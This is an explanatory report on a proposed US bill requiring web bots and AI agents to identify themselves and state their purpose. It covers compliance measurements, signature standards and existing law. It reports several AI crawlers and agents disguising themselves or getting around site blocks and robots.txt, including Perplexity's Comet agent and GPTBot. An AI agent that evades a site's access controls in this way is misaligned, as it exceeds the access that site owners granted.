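|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome (various operators) | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Average compliance across all categories of bot fell from 62% to 31% to 26% as the rules became stricter. Some of the individual figures are hard to interpret. The 30-second wait was not part of the official robots.txt standard, and some bots would have left gaps that long anyway. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler if a file doesn't mention Applebot. The university had exempted Google's crawler from the ban, so Applebot may have been following its published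 policy.

Headless Chrome is a browser that runs without a visible window, usually controlled by a script. Its name identifies the software but not who is using it. The very low compliance of bots that use it suggests that anonymous operators behave worse than the large AI companies, although operators who plan to ignore the rules also have the most reason to stay anonymous.

More recent data suggest that a company's compliance can change. According to PPC Land, TollBit found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified in the first half of 2026 reached pages that European sites had put off limits. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. It had complied fully with the university's ban in 2025, before OpenAI withdrew its promise that the bot would obey.

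The two studies measured different things, so the change in OpenAI's policy may not explain the whole difference. TollBit counts any visit to a forbidden page as a violation, even if the bot's operator says robots.txt does not apply to visits a user requests. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey robots.txt. ChatGPT-User identified itself during the visits that TollBit counted as violations.

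### Is anonymity or aggressive crawling the problem?

The EFF blames "overaggressive crawling" for the strain on publishers' servers and argued, in opposing New York's bill, that identifying the crawlers won't solve it. It recommends technical measures that target the harmful behaviour and preserve anonymous access. Publishers reply that they need to recognize bots in order to limit them, and the campaign's piece in San Saba News compares trying to limit them to Whac-a-Mole.

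The EFF is right that the load on a server depends on how many requests a bot sends, not on whether it identifies itself. A thousand requests a second will strain a small server even if the bot gives its name, and the university logs and Thales's data both include named bots that crawl heavily. The EFF's objection therefore applies more strongly to the House bill's second prohibition, which applies whether or not a burden is likely, than to the first.

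Whether a publisher can limit an anonymous bot depends largely on how many addresses the bot uses. A bot that requests 60,000 pages in an hour from one address is requesting 1,000 pages a minute. The site doesn't need to know who runs the bot to limit it, because it can slow down any address that requests more than 60 pages a minute. But if the bot uses residential proxies in 20,000 homes, each address requests only three pages in the hour, and any limit strict enough to stop the bot would also stop ordinary readers.

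The publishers' reply is therefore convincing for bots that spread their requests across many addresses. If such a bot gave the same true name with every request, the site could limit its total requests across all addresses. The EFF's alternative works best against bots that use only a few addresses, or that behave differently enough from people for a filter to detect. Thales says residential proxies are highly effective at hiding bots, but doesn't report how much of the load on websites passes through them.

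Publishers could strengthen their case by reporting how much of their server load remains after they limit every bot that gives its name. Politico's figure of a quarter of hosting costs doesn't separate those bots from undisclosed ones. If most of the cost came from crawlers such as Yisou's, Politico could already limit them by name. If most of it came from browser-like visitors using thousands of home connections, a disclosure law would address a problem that Politico's current tools handle badly.

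## How would a bot say who it is and what it wants?

A bot could probably comply with the House bill by putting its name in the user-agent string and stating its purpose in the same request. The bill doesn't require proof that the name is genuine, although websites can already check some names. It also doesn't specify a format for stating a purpose, and no standard format exists.

### How can a website check a bot's name?

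The user-agent string is the only method of identification the bill mentions. It is also the weakest, because anyone can type "GPTBot" into it.

Many websites already refuse visitors that identify themselves as well-known AI bots. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited 10,000 of the most popular sites under different names, changing only the user-agent string and keeping the pages, network and software the same. They counted a refusal only if the site had accepted a Chrome string at almost the same moment. About 21% of sites refused a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User. Across all the AI names they tried, the figure ranged from 18% to 28%, compared with 5.7% for an unfamiliar research bot and 0.5% for Firefox.

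Many of these refusals were justified, since the researchers were not OpenAI. They also sent a sample of requests through Anthropic's real Claude bot, which received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to give their imitation of it. Most of the sites that refused the imitation were therefore checking something besides the bot's name.

Sites usually verify a bot's identity by its IP address. AI companies publish lists of the addresses their bots use, so a site can check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot is using one of OpenAI's. A site can also do a reverse lookup, which finds the name attached to an address in the internet's naming system. If the name is Google's, the site then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is needed because whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, but only Google decides which addresses its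 names lead to.

A match shows that the request came from a computer the company uses, but not what the bot is for. Address checks also suit large companies better than small ones. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, an IETF draft (Meunier and Major, 2026), points out that many bots run on rented cloud computers, whose addresses belong to the cloud company. Buying a block of addresses is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. An AI agent in a person's own browser uses that person's home connection, whose address no company could put on a public list.

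#### Signed requests

Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, propose that bots sign their requests. Their method, Web Bot Auth, uses a pair of digital keys. The bot's operator keeps one key secret and publishes the other on a website. The bot uses the secret key to compute a signature, and the site it visits checks that signature with the published key. Without the secret key, an impostor should not be able to produce a valid signature.

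A signed request has three extra lines. One gives the web address where the operator publishes its keys, another states which parts of the request the signature covers and when it expires, and the last contains the signature itself. The site fetches the keys on the bot's first visit and can store them for later visits. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, because anyone who intercepts one could reuse it until it expires.

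A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that web address signed the request. According to the draft, the signature doesn't show who operates the bot, whether the bot is harmless or whether the site has authorized the visit. An operator whose address gets blocked can set up another. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a signature doesn't show whether an AI model is involved, since an ordinary script can use the same credentials.

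The main benefit is that a site can recognize a returning bot and limit its total requests, wherever they come from.

Signatures could also help settle disputes like the one between Cloudflare and Perplexity. Perplexity said some of the disputed traffic came from other customers of BrowserBase, a remote browser service. The draft describes a request with two signatures, one from an agent and one from the remote browser it uses. If BrowserBase and its customers had all signed requests this way, websites could have told the customers apart.

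Cloudflare already checks these signatures. It has one programme for bots that register with it and another for agents that sign their requests. *web-bot-auth*, an online explainer, reports that Cloudflare recommends signatures that expire after about a minute. The IETF group working on the method was due to submit its specifications by the end of April 2026, but they were still drafts in September.

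Most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is a bot, a person or someone trying to hide. Signatures therefore help sites recognize bots that identify themselves, but not disguised ones.

The bill would still require a bot that signs its requests to send an accurate user-agent string. Agents that control a real browser often send that browser's usual string so that pages display properly, but they could add their own names at the end.

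### How could a bot state its purpose?

The bill would require a bot to disclose its purpose when it requests access, "in a format that the website operator can access". If companies described their purposes in different ways, a person could read the descriptions, but a filter could not easily act on them. Since the FTC could not prescribe a format, the industry would have to agree on one.

The closest existing work is by the IETF's AI Preferences group, which began in January 2025. Its signals let a site tell bots how they may use its content, whereas the bill requires bots to disclose their planned use to the site.

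Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, the group's September draft, define three uses:

- AI training, which means using content to change what a generative model has learned;
- AI use, which means giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied it directly;
- search, which means helping people find the original page, with a link to it and no AI summary.

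A site could write `train-ai=n, search=y` to refuse AI training and allow search. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) describes how a site could put such a preference in robots.txt or send it with a page. Like robots.txt, these preferences are requests, and under the vocabulary draft, whether to follow them is up to the bot's operator or other law.

Progress has been slow. The group's official record, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, shows that it postponed its August 2025 deadline by a year. It then missed the new deadline, since the September draft still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect a consensus. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that participants are close to agreeing on definitions of training and search but still dispute the broader category of AI use.

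Search is contentious partly because search engines could require sites to accept AI training to appear in their results. IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an unofficial, AI-generated account of a March meeting, mentions this concern and adds that search is hard to define now that AI is part of ordinary search engines.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to support a simpler proposal by 2027. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft by Kelley of Anthropic dated October 30, 2026, describes a special name that a site could list in robots.txt as if it were a bot. By adding a rule for that name, the site would ask every company not to train AI on the pages the rule covers. The IETF has not endorsed the signal, but Cooper thinks it could become the usual method anyway if those four companies adopt it.

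The opt-out would save publishers from listing every training crawler, but it would not tell them who was visiting or why. A company that disguises its crawler also has little reason to honour the opt-out.

A bot could borrow the IETF group's vocabulary to describe its own plans, but the vocabulary covers only some of the purposes listed in the bill:

| Purpose listed in the bill | Closest category in the IETF draft |
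|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning a generative model | AI training |
| Looking up pages for a generative model as it writes an answer | AI use |
| Search indexing | Search, if results link to the page and do not summarize it |
| Text and data mining without generative AI | None |

A bot that compares prices or looks for broken links would also have to describe its purpose in its own words.

Another draft comes closer to what the bill needs. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web Bot Auth* (2026) describes a file in which an operator publishes its bot's identity, purpose, expected rate of visits and keys. Websites could read the file automatically, and a bot could link to it in each request.

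Meunier and Major's draft also lets a bot add a signed line about its intent to a request. They do not define what the line should contain, and they removed a purpose field from their own example in an earlier revision. The signature would prove who made the statement, but not that it was true.

### An example request

The following request would plausibly satisfy the House bill's definition. It comes from a fictional bot that collects articles for a search engine and for training a generative model. The last three lines are shortened.

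```
GET /news/flood-report HTTP/1.1
Host: newspaper.example
User-Agent: ArticleFetcher/2.0 (bot; fetcher.example/about)
From: crawling@fetcher.example
Bot-Purpose: search indexing; training a generative AI model
Signature-Agent: sig="fetcher.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "user-agent" "bot-purpose" ...)
Signature: sig=:K2qGT5srn2...:
```

The top two lines identify the requested page and its site. The user-agent string gives the bot's name and the address of a page that, in this example, names the company behind the bot. "From" gives an email address for complaints. "Bot-Purpose" is an invented label because no standard one exists. The signature covers both the name and the purpose, so changing either in transit would make the signature invalid.

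The table shows what would happen if the operator changed one element and left the rest alone.

| Change | Effect under the House bill | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the user-agent string | The bot becomes a stealth bot, because it no longer identifies itself as the bill requires | Filters that look for its name miss it |
| Replace the string with Chrome's | It becomes a stealth bot, and the second prohibition applies if the operator meant it to look human | The site may count it as a reader |
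| Remove the purpose line | It becomes a stealth bot, because the linked page names only the company | The site doesn't know how the company will use the article |
| Mention search but not training | It becomes a stealth bot, because it leaves out a planned use | The site may admit a training crawler by mistake |
| Remove the link | Probably none, although New York's bill would require the company's name | The site may not know who is responsible |
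| Remove the email address | None | Complaining is harder |
| Remove the signature | None | The site cannot be sure that the name is genuine |

A stealth bot in the table would still violate the first prohibition only if its visits were likely to burden a site.

A separate purpose line might also go unread. Web servers commonly log the user-agent string but ignore lines they do not recognize. The operator could set its server to log the line, so the line is arguably in a format the operator "can access". A cautious company would also state the purpose on the page that the user-agent string links to.

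### Crawlers with more than one purpose

A crawler that serves both search and AI can satisfy the bill by listing both purposes, but the publisher still has to allow or block it for both. A site that blocks a search engine's crawler risks losing readers who come from search.

Kelley's opt-out would let a site admit a crawler but refuse training, but the companies will not all apply it the same way. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google it will also cover grounding in Gemini, which means looking up pages to support an AI answer. Sites that use Microsoft's older opt-out will lose that protection on March 1, 2027 unless they switch. Cooper criticizes the proposal for lacking a matching signal for search, since Google and Microsoft run almost the whole web search market and could have made it simple to allow search while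 refusing training.

The word "search" could also mislead publishers. The IETF draft's definition excludes AI summaries, but many people would count a results page with a summary at the top as search. A crawler that collected pages for such summaries and disclosed only "search indexing" would probably not meet the bill's requirement, because the bill lists retrieval-augmented generation separately.

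The IETF draft's search category includes training models that only help run the search engine, for example by ranking results. The bill lists training as a purpose and makes no exception for these models. A company that followed the IETF's definition and wrote only "search" might therefore leave out a use that the bill requires it to disclose.

### Data collected for unknown uses

Some operators collect pages before they know how anyone will use them. Common Crawl, for example, cannot list every project that might use a page from its public archive five years from now. The bill covers only "proposed" uses, so unforeseen ones should fall outside it, but it doesn't specify whose proposals count. If an archive knows that AI companies regularly train on its copies, a court could decide that training is a proposed use even though the archive trains no models itself.

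The bill requires an operator to state a bot's "specific" purpose, and "data collection" tells a publisher almost nothing. Listing every conceivable use would be legally safer but hardly more informative. If every crawler claimed every purpose, publishers could not use the statements to decide which crawlers to admit.

A better statement would give the bot's current purpose and any likely reuse, such as "public web archive; others may use copies to train AI". A scraping firm could state, without naming its customers, that it resells articles to AI developers. The bill does not clearly require this much detail.

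The IETF's preference signals may work better for later uses because they apply to the content and not just the visit. If a site sends `train-ai=n` with an article and the archive keeps that signal with its copy, a company that finds the copy years later can still see that the publisher objected to training. A bot's disclosure informs the publisher only once, when the later uses may not yet be known.

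### Blocking, charging and login walls

Websites already use several methods to control bots, and most work only on bots they can recognize.

Blocking is the most common response. Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediary companies set most of the refusals they measured, and that 88% of the refusals of AI bots that fetch pages for users did not appear in the sites' robots.txt files, so a bot could obey the file and still be blocked. Its operator could then accept the refusal, ask the site for access or disguise the bot. In the same test, giving a browser's name got past nearly all of these blocks.

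Charging bots has a similar weakness, whether a site uses Cloudflare's service or a common protocol for permission and payment like the one *terms.txt* proposes. A bot that passes for a human reader pays only what a human would, which is usually nothing.

Login walls can stop some disguised bots. Reddit, which supports the bill, planned to start testing a login-only version of its site in the last quarter of 2026, according to AdExchanger. Its reasons included keeping AI companies from scraping its content and improving ad targeting.

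A disguised bot needs an account to get through a login wall, and the site can then count its requests by account, whatever IP addresses they come from. If each account could open 200 pages a day, copying 100,000 pages in a day would take 500 accounts. Creating that many is tedious but possible. In its ticket-resale lawsuits, the FTC has described brokers who controlled thousands of accounts.

Login walls turn away people as well as bots. A reader who follows a link to a local newspaper may leave when asked to register, and the newspaper then loses the advertising income from that visit. Search engines cannot index the pages unless the site lets their crawlers in, which requires a reliable way to recognize them. A login wall therefore suits Reddit, where many people already have accounts, better than a site that depends on casual visitors.

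### Is compliance easy?

TollBit, which sells tools for monitoring AI traffic, calls compliance "technically very easy". It argues that having a bot identify itself is much simpler and cheaper than the methods scraping firms use to hide, such as routing requests through home internet connections.

A student could disclose a script's name in a minute by changing its user-agent string to "HeadlineCounter (bot; student project on word use)". That string would arguably disclose the script's purpose too. The student would mainly need to know that the law existed.

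Stating a purpose is harder for a large company. If its search, advertising and research teams all use the same collection of pages, the company has to track what each team plans to do with them. TollBit cites Googlebot as a well-behaved bot that already identifies itself, but Google would still have to make sure the bot's stated purpose covered every AI product that used the pages it collected.

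AI agents pose a different problem because their purpose depends on the user. One person may ask an agent to check a train time, and another may ask it to summarize a magazine article. The developer could state that the agent fetches pages at a user's request and passes them to a generative model. That may be specific enough, and it wouldn't reveal to every website what each user is trying to do.

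For many AI companies, the main drawback of complying would be losing access to pages. Scraping firms pay to disguise their bots because it works. An AI company that switched from a browser's name to its own could find, as Chen and colleagues did, that about one site in five refused it. It would then have to negotiate, pay or do without those pages. Publishers want this result, so they wouldn't see it as an argument against the bill. But TollBit's comparison between the cost of identifying a bot and the cost of hiding it leaves out the value of the pages.

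### Would identification favour large companies?

The bill does not require companies to register or pay, although critics of identification standards worry that websites will end up admitting only the bots of companies that can afford to do both. Sending an honest user-agent string is free, and a company of any size can do it.

Signed requests also require less from an operator than the older address checks. The operator needs a website where it can publish its keys and software that can sign requests, but it doesn't need its own block of addresses or an agreement with each site it visits. Meunier and Major present this as an advantage for small operators, since a student with a personal website could sign requests as securely as Google does.

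However, a signature is of little use to a site operator who doesn't know the signer. An operator who sees a valid signature from Google can guess what Google wants, but a signature from an unknown start-up proves only that the start-up controls its own web address. Busy site operators are likely to rely on a list of approved bots kept by a company such as Cloudflare, and small bot operators would then have to get onto that list. Cloudflare helped write the signature draft, runs a registry of bots, sells filtering and offers a service that charges crawlers, so it could gain a great deal of influence over whose bots can read the web.

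Being unknown currently seems to help a bot, and the available measurements do not yet show small operators at a disadvantage. Sites refused an unfamiliar research bot about a quarter as often as they refused a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User, even though neither could prove its name. This may be because many filters look for particular names and let other bots through.

That could change if the bill passed. Once most legitimate bots identified themselves, a site could block every unapproved bot with less risk of blocking useful ones. People Inc. has already decided to block all bots. If many publishers did the same, a new search engine would have to ask thousands of sites for permission, while sites that depend on Google for readers would keep admitting its crawler.

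Charging for access could widen the gap. At a cent a page, collecting 100 million pages would cost $1 million, which a large AI company could easily pay and a university research group probably could not. A site could charge researchers less, but it would first have to check which bots belonged to researchers, and it could not do that from a signature alone.

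## What can website owners already do under existing law?

Website owners can already sue over some bots, but no general federal law makes it unlawful just to disguise a bot as a person. Existing law applies when a bot gets past a barrier, harms a server or copies protected work, or when its operator breaks an agreement. Publishers that run a real bot filter probably have their best claim under the ban on circumventing technical protection measures. In July 2026, two courts considered how that ban applies to disguised bots and reached different results.

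### Computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding one's authorized access. It is a criminal law, but a victim can also sue under it, usually by showing at least $5,000 in losses. In scraping cases, it is hard to decide whether a website that shows a page to everyone has authorized a bot to read it.

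The Supreme Court interpreted the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer was paid to look up a licence plate in a police database. Although his purpose was improper, he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database. *Web Scraping Digest: 9th Circuit Addresses Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, describes the Court's test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning a person either may or may not enter a given part of a system. A bot's undisclosed purpose therefore matters less under the CFAA than whether the page was open to it. The Court did not decide whether a written policy can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can.

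In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this reasoning to public web pages. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn told it to stop and used technical measures against bots. The court upheld a preliminary order that let hiQ continue. It thought the ban on access "without authorization" probably did not apply to pages that anyone could open without a password. The ruling was preliminary and binds only courts in that region, but it makes the CFAA a weak basis for suing over a disguised bot that reads free news articles.

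Requiring a password makes the owner's case much stronger. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held that a platform could revoke a company's access to users' accounts even though the users had shared their passwords with the company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the access became unauthorized when the company continued after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Reddit's plan to test a login-only site could therefore help it in court as well as in counting each visitor's requests.

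The CFAA also prohibits sending commands to a computer in order to damage it, and making a website unavailable counts as damage. Someone who deliberately floods a site with requests can violate this provision even if every request carries the bot's real name. A student whose script overloads a site because of a bug probably doesn't, because the student didn't intend the damage.

### Does an AI agent have to identify itself?

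Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity nearly answered this question, but the appeals court decided the case on another ground. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when the agent in its Comet browser was shopping for a customer, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon wanted agents to act openly in its store, and had told Perplexity not to use Comet's agent there at all. Amazon alleged that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that a Comet update got around it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (2025).

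A district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' Amazon accounts in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later and overturned it on August 4. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA because the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It rejected Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law for the same reason.

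The court therefore did not decide whether Comet had permission to enter the accounts or had to identify itself. It limited its ruling to the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit turned down Amazon's next request on September 10. The case continues in the district court.

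The ruling probably doesn't help companies that crawl the web from their own servers. A training crawler's requests don't come from a customer's browser, so the company itself accesses the site. Even for agents, the result could change if the developer had more control. In a comment published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with a 2007 dispute over ticket software. Ticketmaster won against the software's maker on several legal theories even though, as Goldman understands it, ticket brokers operated the software themselves.

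Under the House bill, liability would not depend on whose computer accessed the site. If Perplexity designed Comet's agent to pass for a human shopper, the FTC, but not Amazon, could argue that Perplexity violated the second prohibition even though it was the customer who accessed Amazon. Perplexity could reply that the agent looked like an ordinary browser because it worked inside one.

### Breaking a site's terms

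A website's terms of use can prohibit bots, require them to identify themselves or limit how quickly they request pages. As a contract, the terms bind only people who have agreed to them. Clicking a button to create an account usually counts as agreement. A link to the terms at the bottom of a page is much weaker evidence of agreement, especially if the visitor is a bot that isn't programmed to read them.

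LinkedIn had more success with its terms than with the CFAA. After the appeal, the district court found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited hiQ's scraping. The parties settled in December 2022, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), however, a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a data firm, from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. Bright Data had accounts, but the judge read the terms as covering only what it did while using them.

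Copyright law also limits contract claims, because it preempts some state-law claims that are really about copying. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court considered the claim equivalent to a copyright claim, which Genius could not bring because it did not own the lyrics. A newspaper's contract claim might also be preempted if it sued over a term that prohibited copying articles. It would have a stronger claim under a term that required bots to give their names, because copyright law includes no such duty. But it would still need to show that the bot's operator had agreed to the term, and to prove its losses from the false name.

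Contract law is now central to Amazon's campaign against shopping agents. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling left Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms. On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers that Muse's access violated terms they had agreed to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day and that both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, though Amazon could evidently recognize it anyway.

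Amazon's terms are useful against agents because its customers have accounts. Similar terms would be much less useful to a newspaper whose articles anyone can open. Amazon's terms also put some of the legal risk on the customer. Goldman worries that people could face serious liability for everyday activities if they had to check whether every site allowed their software.

### Trespass to a server

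Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone else's movable property, and courts have applied it to servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge, which combined listings from several auction sites, was sending eBay about 100,000 requests a day. When eBay blocked its IP addresses, Bidder's Edge continued through proxies. The requests were under 2% of eBay's traffic, but a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, partly because eBay's system could suffer if others did the same.

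California's Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. Intel lost because the emails had not damaged its computers or interfered with how they worked. The court held that the time employees spent reading and discussing the emails was not an injury to the computers. Other states have their own versions of the claim, but an owner generally needs evidence that a bot harmed the system or threatened to.

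Wikimedia's figures on bandwidth and costly requests are the kind of evidence that would help a trespass claim, but Wikimedia would still have to show how much of the load came from the company it sued. In California, a publisher that lost readers to a chatbot would probably lose a trespass claim if its server had handled the crawler easily.

Like trespass, the House bill's first prohibition concerns harm to a website's operation, but a violation would be easier to prove. The visits would only have to be reasonably likely to burden the site, and the burden could fall on its "commercial operation" instead of its computers. A court that read that phrase broadly would allow claims like the one Intel lost. Trespass is broader in that it also covers bots that give their real names. The publisher can also bring a trespass claim itself and keep any damages.

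### Copyright and fair use

A bot that downloads an article makes a copy of it, and copying without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The main exception is fair use, which depends on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement if the owner registered the work in time.

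Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge did not extend this to pirated books that Anthropic kept in a permanent library, and the company later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors lost mainly because they offered too little evidence that Meta's model harmed the market for their books. Neither ruling binds other courts, and a news publisher may have better evidence that AI answers compete with its articles.

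The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and dozens of other titles, is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, but not the main one, that training on the articles infringed copyright. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself. Stein (2025) held in *Opinion & Order* that copyright law preempted this claim because it concerned unauthorized use of copyrighted work. He let a claim of contributory infringement (helping others to infringe) continue. According to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*, OpenAI argued in June 2026 that a recent Supreme Court decision ruled out such a claim by four news companies.

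A bot's disguise usually makes little difference to whether its operator infringed copyright. A crawler that identifies itself as Chrome makes the same copy of an article as one that identifies itself as GPTBot. A publisher could cite *Bartz* to argue that the way a company obtained a work matters, and that disguised access resembles piracy. The company would answer that the publisher was showing the article to everyone for free. In practice, the disguise matters more because the publisher may not know whom to sue. It can file a case against an unnamed defendant and ask the judge to let it subpoena internet companies for the name, but that is slow and may lead only to a proxy service.

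Copyright also doesn't protect facts. A bot can collect prices, train times or sports results without infringing, as long as it doesn't also copy protected text or images. If it downloads a whole page to extract a few facts, its operator may still have a good fair-use defence.

### Circumventing technical protection

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) comes closest to a ban on disguising bots. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 with encrypted films and software in mind, but its definition of circumvention includes avoiding or bypassing a measure. Anyone injured by a violation can sue without having to prove how much money they lost, because a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

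#### Is robots.txt a protection measure?

Ziff Davis argued that its robots.txt files, which disallowed GPTBot, controlled access to its sites, and that OpenAI circumvented them by scraping the sites anyway. Judge Stein rejected this on December 15, 2025, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. A bot can open a page that the file puts off limits without entering a password or solving a challenge. He also held that ignoring a request is not circumvention, and distinguished a 2007 case in which a robots.txt file had prevented people from viewing an archived website.

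Ziff Davis then tried to add an allegation that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the files after its employees found that obeying them hindered their work. Stein rejected the addition in a second *Opinion & Order* (2025), issued three days later. Even if the allegation was true, the files worked only when a bot's maker chose to obey them.

The House bill would not change the result, since a bot that made the required disclosures could still ignore robots.txt.

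#### Google and Reddit against SerpApi

Website owners can also use systems that block bots, rather than rely on requests. Google introduced one, SearchGuard, in January 2025 to protect its search results. It sends unfamiliar visitors a small program that requires information about their browser. An ordinary browser supplies this without the user noticing, but most bots cannot. SerpApi, a Texas company that sells data from Google's search results, allegedly got past SearchGuard by making its requests look human, and by solving the test once and sharing the resulting permission with other browsers.

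Google sued in December 2025, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed its claims on July 20, 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) gives two reasons for the dismissal. Many search results contain nothing protected by copyright, so a system guarding them does not control access to a copyrighted work. Other results include licensed images, but Google had not shown that the images' owners authorized it to protect them with SearchGuard.

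The judge did accept that Google had adequately alleged circumvention. At least in her view, making automated requests look human to get past a barrier can count as circumvention if the barrier protects the right kind of work with its owner's permission.

The judge let Google revise its claim about the licensed material, and Google filed an amended complaint on August 10. Search Engine Journal reports that Google added terms from its licensing contracts, including one that requires reasonable efforts to protect a partner's content from outside access. SerpApi (2026) again moved to dismiss, arguing that Google still had not plausibly alleged that any copyright owner authorized it to use SearchGuard. The court scheduled a hearing for September 29.

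Reddit has had more success with a similar claim. In October 2025 it sued SerpApi, two other data companies and Perplexity, accusing them of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. SerpApi allegedly sold a way past SearchGuard, and Perplexity allegedly paid to use it. At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let Reddit's main DMCA claims against SerpApi and Perplexity continue. According to Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026), he distinguished Google's case because Reddit's licensing agreement with Google named specific prohibited uses, whereas Google had only asserted generally that it held licences.

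Engelmayer dismissed another DMCA claim, which concerned measures that restrict how people use a work after they obtain it. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that SearchGuard controls only access. Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims also failed because copyright law preempted them.

Neither judge has decided whether the accusations are true. At this stage a judge assumes they are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

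#### Could a newspaper use the DMCA?

A newspaper that filters bots on its own site avoids both of the problems Google had. Its articles are copyrighted, and it usually owns the copyrights, so it can authorize the filter itself. If the filter blocked a crawler that used its own name, and the crawler came back disguised as Chrome, the newspaper could argue that the crawler's operator had bypassed an access control. The operator might reply that a filter doesn't "effectively" control access if it admits any visitor that claims to be a browser. That argument is stronger against a simple list of blocked names than against a system like SearchGuard, which tests the visitor's browser.

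The possible damages depend on how a court counts acts of circumvention. If a disguised crawler got past the filter to take 500 articles and the court counted each request as a separate act, the newspaper could receive between $100,000 and $1.25 million. If the court instead counted the whole crawl as one act, the award would be between $200 and $2,500. The bill's civil penalties raise the same question.

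A disguised bot does not circumvent a barrier if the newspaper's page has no filter, login or test. Under Stein's ruling, adding a robots.txt file would probably not help.

### Deceptive practices

The FTC Act already prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC could try to apply this test to a bot that gives a false name, which matters because a website owner might well refuse the bot if it gave its real one. But the owner of a large news site is not clearly a consumer, and often only software reads the name. The FTC could also call the practice unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh.

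The FTC would have an easier case against a company that broke a public promise about its bots. If an AI company told website owners that its crawler obeyed robots.txt and then programmed it not to, the company would have made a false statement that owners relied on. The risk of such a case gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI has removed its statement that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt, so the FTC could not use that statement as the basis for a case about visits made after the removal.

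The same power could help with a weakness in the House bill, which requires a company to disclose the uses it proposes but doesn't hold the company to them. If a crawler's operator stated "search indexing only" and later trained a model on the pages, the FTC could argue that the operator had broken its promise. A more specific disclosure would make that argument stronger.

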